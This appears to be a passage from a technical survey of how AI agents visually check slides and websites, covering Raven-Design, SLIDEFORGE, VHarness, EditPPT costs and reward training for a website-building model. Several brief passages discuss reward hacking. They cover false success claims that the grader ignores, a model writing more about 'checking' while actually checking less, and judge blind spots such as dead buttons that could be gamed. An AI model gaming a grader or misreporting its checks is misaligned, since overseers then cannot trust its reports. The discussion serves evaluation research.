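Raven-Design, the design agent in *Raven*, has software that checks for 68 types of issue on every build of a deck based on a user's template. Only nine of these block publication. After the checks, any slide that the agent hasn't inspected goes to a second reviewer with an empty context.

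This saves the agent some work and gives those slides a fresh reviewer, but the slides that the agent inspected don't get one. If the agent changes a slide after viewing it, the harness has to mark the slide as uninspected again, or the reviewer will never receive the new version.

EverMind AI, which develops Raven, compared Raven-Design with Claude Code on PresentBench, a set of 238 slide-generation tasks. A judge model answered about 54 yes-or-no questions per deck, and the answers determined the deck's score from 0 to 100.

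| Model | Claude Code | Raven-Design | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.3 | 80.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.4 | 72.9 | 20.5 |

The whole system produced these gains, and inspection can't explain all of the larger one. Visual design and layout is one of five equally weighted parts of the score, so it is worth 20 points. The other parts cover presentation fundamentals and the completeness, correctness and fidelity of the content. Even if Luna's layouts had gone from zero to full marks, half a point of the gain would have come from these other parts, and their real share is surely much larger.

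Raven-Design also fixes the coordinates and typography in advance and lets the agent fill the slots. This probably helps a weak model a lot, because it has fewer chances to put a box in the wrong place. The comparison is also slightly inexact, since the averages leave out failed decks and some configurations didn't attempt all 238 tasks. To find out what the second reviewer contributes, EverMind would have to turn it off and change nothing else.

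### SlideForge: from the component to the deck

The gate and Raven-Design both start checking only once there is a slide to look at. *SLIDEFORGE* starts earlier, checking each rebuilt component before it assembles the deck and then checking the assembled deck. It can do this because a map links every visible part of a slide to the objects in the PowerPoint file. Before editing, the system uses the map to list which parts it may change and which it must preserve, and the verifier later checks the finished deck against that list. When a component fails its check, the system revises only that component's settings.

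On five decks of six slides each, the restyling needed an average of 3.0 such corrections per deck and always finished, though finishing only means that its own verifier accepted the result. In a separate evaluation of edited elements from 30 decks, 91.6% of text changes scored at least 3, compared with 72.7% of charts and tables and 71.2% of icons and diagrams.

The system couldn't repair some of the remaining faults because the language model couldn't describe very intricate shapes and the image generator couldn't produce transparent backgrounds, which left some pictures with a solid fill. Further inspection doesn't help when an agent has no way to fix the faults it finds. The system's developers also warn that the verifier's mistakes can spread, since a false alarm causes the system to change something that was fine.

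### VHarness: asking another model to look

An agent that looks at its own slide still has to judge it with its own eyesight. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built VHarness, which lets a coding agent put visual questions to another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agent has five tools, some named after the programmers' commands for searching and comparing text:

- `transcribe` describes the overall structure of the target image.
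- `grep` finds an element, such as "the blue logo", and returns its position.
- `inspect` describes a region in detail, including fonts and colors.
- `align` answers whether a region matches a given text or description, with true or false.
- `diff` compares the target with the render and lists the mismatches, with their positions in both pictures.

`align` and `diff` both return the judgment of a second model. Despite its name, `align` doesn't measure whether two boxes line up, and `diff` doesn't subtract one picture from the other. Still, each call requires an answer about something specific.

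Each agent decides whether and when to call the tools, and stops when the render seems complete to it. The agents had to reproduce 100 web pages, posters and slides as HTML, and 100 graphics as vector drawings. The table shows how closely the outlines in their renders matched those in the originals, with 1 for a perfect match.

| Model | HTML, without tools | HTML, with tools | Drawings, without tools | Drawings, with tools |
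|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.539 | 0.582 | 0.614 | 0.648 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.652 | 0.694 | 0.699 | 0.702 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.326 | 0.432 | 0.317 | 0.436 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.709 | 0.806 | 0.726 | 0.767 |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | 0.831 | 0.855 |

The last row is the most informative because GPT-6 Astra answered its own questions there. It improved slightly without help from a model with better vision. The specific questions may have helped it detect more, or the extra calls may have let it reason for longer.

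Yang and colleagues also let GPT-5.6 Sol consult the same Gemini model freely, without the fixed tools, while it rebuilt 100 objects in 3D. This produced 30% to 71% of the improvement seen with the five tools, depending on the measure. So a second model helps by itself, and a fixed set of questions adds substantially to that. Part of the benefit may also come from persistence, since the agent with the tools kept refining after the agent without them had stopped. However, the agent with the tools was already ahead at the same number of renders.

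GLM-5.2, a text-only model, could also do the tasks. It scored 0.591 on a random half of the HTML tasks, higher than GPT-5.5 scored on the full set with its own vision.

The biggest obstacle to using VHarness for ordinary slides is that `diff` needs a target picture, which a person asking for a new deck doesn't have. The agent could instead compare its slide with the template, or use `align` to test each requirement in the request, but the experiments covered only copying still images.

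### What it costs, and when to skip it

The measured costs are for whole runs, so they give only an upper limit on the cost of inspection. The jobs also differ too much for a ranking. EditPPT is Kim and colleagues' own slide editor.

| System | Job | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Anthropic's slide skill, Sonnet 5 | One editing request | $0.39 | 1.6 minutes |
| EditPPT, Sonnet 5 | One editing request | $0.92 | 4.9 minutes |
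| Raven-Design | One showcase deck | About $0.80 | 19 to 65 minutes |
| *SLIDEFORGE* | Taking apart and restyling six slides | $4.59 | 18 minutes |

After each edit, EditPPT compares the objects on the slide with their earlier state, without looking at the slide itself, and a language model reads the differences. If the edit missed something, the agent adds the missing change. If it damaged something, the software restores the old version and the agent tries again, up to three attempts in all. With GPT-6 Luna, 57 tasks needed such a retry. On those tasks, the checking raised the success rate by 10.5 percentage points, and the cost rose from 5.3 to 9.2 cents per task.

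Kim and colleagues left the visual check off because edits rarely spoiled the appearance of a slide. They audited 3,149 edited slides whose render had changed and found new defects in 116 (3.7%). Two raters reviewed 88 of those, and at least one rater confirmed a defect in 72. At the 3.7% rate, an agent has to view about 27 slides to find one with a new defect. If rendering and checking a slide cost a hypothetical one cent, that would be 27 cents per defective slide. The cost per defect caught would be higher, because the model would miss some.

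That may still be worthwhile for a deck that someone will show to a client. The rate also comes from a cautious editor working on slides people had already laid out. An agent that builds slides from scratch makes many more mistakes, as GPT-5 did on GDPval, so the case for skipping the visual check doesn't apply to new decks.

A small specialized model could make the check cheaper. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to say whether an edit had introduced a serious visual defect, using examples that people had confirmed. Its accuracy on artificial test edits rose from 60% to 93.2%. But when defects are rare, even an accurate checker raises many false alarms. Suppose it is right 93.2% of the time on both good and bad slides, and 3.7% of slides are bad. The share of its alarms that are genuine is then

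$$\frac{0.037 \times 0.932}{0.037 \times 0.932 + 0.963 \times 0.068} \approx 0.34$$

About two out of three alarms would be false. An agent that edited every flagged slide would change more good slides than bad ones, so it should confirm each defect before editing.

### Training on the rendered result

Developers who train their own models can reward them for how the finished work looks. Dou and colleagues did this with Qwen3.8-27B. When the agent finishes a website, a separate program builds it, opens it in a browser and calculates the reward:

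$$R = G \times (0.6\,f_{\text{code}} + 0.4\,f_{\text{judge}})$$

$G$ is 1 if the website builds and renders, and 0 otherwise. For copying tasks, $f_{\text{code}}$ compares the render's pixels with the original's, and for websites built from a description, it checks for the required sections. $f_{\text{judge}}$ is the grade a vision model gives the screenshot. An agent that runs out of time loses 0.1.

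The grader never reads what the agent says about its work, so a false claim of success does not raise the reward. Training then compares the rewards of eight attempts at the same task.

The trained model, WebCoder, did much better than the original on two benchmarks. Vision2Web asks for 66 multi-page websites that match given designs, and Webdev-Bench has 40 projects with requests that arrive one after another. On both, a website that fails to start scores zero. The original model delivered a working site in 48.5% of the Vision2Web tasks and WebCoder in 80.3%. On Webdev-Bench the rates were 95% and 100%. Dividing each score by the delivery rate gives a rough idea of how good the working sites were:

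| Score | Original, all tasks | WebCoder, all tasks | Original, working sites | WebCoder, working sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision2Web, average | 41.1 | 62.4 | 85 | 78 |
| Vision2Web, appearance | 36.4 | 57.7 | 75 | 72 |
| Webdev-Bench, appearance | 77.9 | 81.9 | 82 | 82 |
| Webdev-Bench, interaction | 79.8 | 90.8 | 84 | 91 |

WebCoder delivered many more sites that ran, and on Webdev-Bench their buttons and filters worked better, but the working sites didn't look better on average. The sites that only WebCoder delivered may have been the harder ones, which would hide some progress. The Vision2Web figures are also approximate because that benchmark averages over pages and test cases rather than sites. Still, most of the improvement seems to come from the factor $G$ rather than from nicer pages.

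People who compared 40 pairs of finished Webdev-Bench projects didn't see a large difference either. They preferred WebCoder's version 13 times and the original model's 10 times, with 17 ties, which is too close to establish a preference.

The model also did not clearly learn to look more often. Its use of webshot in copying tasks was about the same after 14 training steps as at the start, though training went on for at least 15 more steps. In between, webshot use fell by 13 percentage points while the word "check" rose from 60 to 85 occurrences per 10,000 words in the model's writing. The reward was also falling at the time, so writing more about checking did not raise it. But the pattern shows why it would be a mistake for a grader to reward an agent for describing its checks.

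A reward based on the picture has weaknesses of its own:

- The judge sees a screenshot and never clicks anything, so a button that does nothing can earn as much as one that works.
- The agent previews its page with the same renderer that grades it. This makes the preview reliable during training, but the model could learn habits that suit only this renderer. A slide model trained on LibreOffice renders would run the same risk in PowerPoint.
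- Dou and colleagues grade each screenshot three times and take the middle score, which removes most of the random variation. It doesn't help if the judge overlooks the same fault every time. The model then has no reason to fix it.

WebCoder doesn't seem to have exploited the first of these. On Webdev-Bench, where a different model operated the finished websites, the interaction score rose most clearly. That is decent evidence that the model learned to build working pages and not just to get high scores from its judge.

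Dou and colleagues didn't train a second copy with a grader that reads only the code, so the study doesn't show how much the rendered reward contributed. They tested another part of the method, which gives more credit to the stages of a run that visibly advanced the website. For tasks with a list of requirements, this part measures progress only when the agent fetches a page from its own running site. Without it, the Vision2Web average fell from 62.4 to 52.6.

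This kind of training takes a lot of compute. Each step used 128 runs, so 29 steps took about 3,700. A typical run in the first stage came to 364,000 tokens, not counting the history that the harness resends at every turn. That adds up to well over a billion tokens to train one 27-billion-parameter model.
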